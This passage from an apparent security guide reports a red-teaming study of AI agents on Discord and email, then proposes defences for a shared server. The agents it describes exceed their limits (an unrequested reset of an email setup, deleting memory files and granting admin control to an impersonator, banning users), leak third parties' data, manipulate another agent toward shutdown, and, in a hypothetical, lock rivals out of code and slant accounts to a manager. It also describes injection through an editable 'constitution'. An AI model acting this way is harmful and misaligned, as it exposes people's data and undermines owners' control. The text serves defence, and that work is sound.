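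The agents often didn't check whether a request was authorized. Two agents listed, created and moved files for a researcher who wasn't their owner and gave no clear reason. Another researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email and said that time was short. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number in its owner's email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with the owner's bank details.

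In one case, an agent named Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. A researcher had told Ash a secret and wanted it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup and asked her twice to confirm. It then did the reset without asking its owner, who had to reinstall the setup. The email was still in the online mailbox.

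Posing as an agent's owner can also work. A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of the agent Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave him administrative control.

The case most relevant to a shared server shows how a person can influence other agents through one agent. A researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to write a "constitution" with him and save a link to it in its memory. He could edit the document online, and later added holidays on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash sent another agent a manipulative message meant to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the Discord server because the document listed them as banned, and shared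 the link with another agent without being asked. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but this didn't help because the instructions arrived as messages and documents.

The same agents also refused many requests, though they were better at refusing those that looked like attacks than those that looked like office work. One decoded a disguised message that was meant to spread from agent to agent, and declined to publish it. It also rejected instructions hidden in an image and false claims of administrator status, in more than 14 variations. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email. Jarvis, which had given away its owner's bank details, refused to alter them, although it had direct access to the stored emails.

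A researcher once asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira decided to stop complying with such requests from her. Another time, a researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen, so they would have reached the same answer even if the email had been true.

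These cases show that such failures happen but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. In a later version of the study, they add that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to them. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may be harder to persuade.

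Shapira and colleagues argue that the weakness is in the model itself, not just the setup, because a model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in the same form and can't reliably tell who wrote what. Identity should therefore be checked outside the model. For Discord, they suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which would probably have exposed the impostor in the private channel.

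Claude Code now has a stronger check for when one user runs several sessions. By default, a session with permission prompts switched off holds a message from another session until the user approves it, unless the sender identifies itself as also running without prompts. A restricted agent then can't silently direct an unrestricted one. In auto mode, the reviewing model also reads each message Claude sends to another agent before the harness delivers it. Neither check covers an email from a stranger or a message from another company's agent.

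On the example server, the simplest rule is that no agent runs a command on another's behalf. If u3 wants a restart and only u1 may request one, u1 should tell u3 to ask the operations manager. The broker can identify the account that calls it but can't detect that u3 persuaded u1 to call, so the rule depends on u1 following it. An identity check also doesn't catch a mistaken request from someone authorized to make it.

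### The example server when nobody has root

Suppose the three agents have contradictory migration orders, separate accounts and no sudo rules, but can all edit the shop's code. They can no longer lock each other's accounts, but they can keep overwriting each other's versions of the backend.

The agents may be able to lock each other out of the code. If the shop account owns the code folder, a program running under that account can change the folder's permissions. The Rust agent could have its backend remove the other agents' write access, then make its own changes through the backend. The Go and TypeScript agents would keep their accounts but could not finish their work. The administrator could reverse this quickly as root, since no agent could have planted a back door in the system itself.

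To prevent this, the administrator has to give the folder to an account that neither the agents nor the shop can use, and make the broker the only way to change the code. With quotas and private settings as well, the agents have few other ways to interfere with each other. The remaining danger is mostly in the backend that is finally chosen. It has to run with the shop's rights, so a fault in it can delete customers' orders without breaking any rule. To guard against such faults, the company needs to test the backend on made-up data and keep a recent backup.

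Agents can also still try persuasion. Their accounts have few rights left, so they can do little on each other's behalf, and the most useful person to persuade is the operations manager, who decides between the migrations. Each agent can describe the conflict in a way that favours its own version or omits the other two. The broker should therefore send the manager all three requests together, with the names of the employees who gave the orders, so that the decision doesn't rest on one agent's description.
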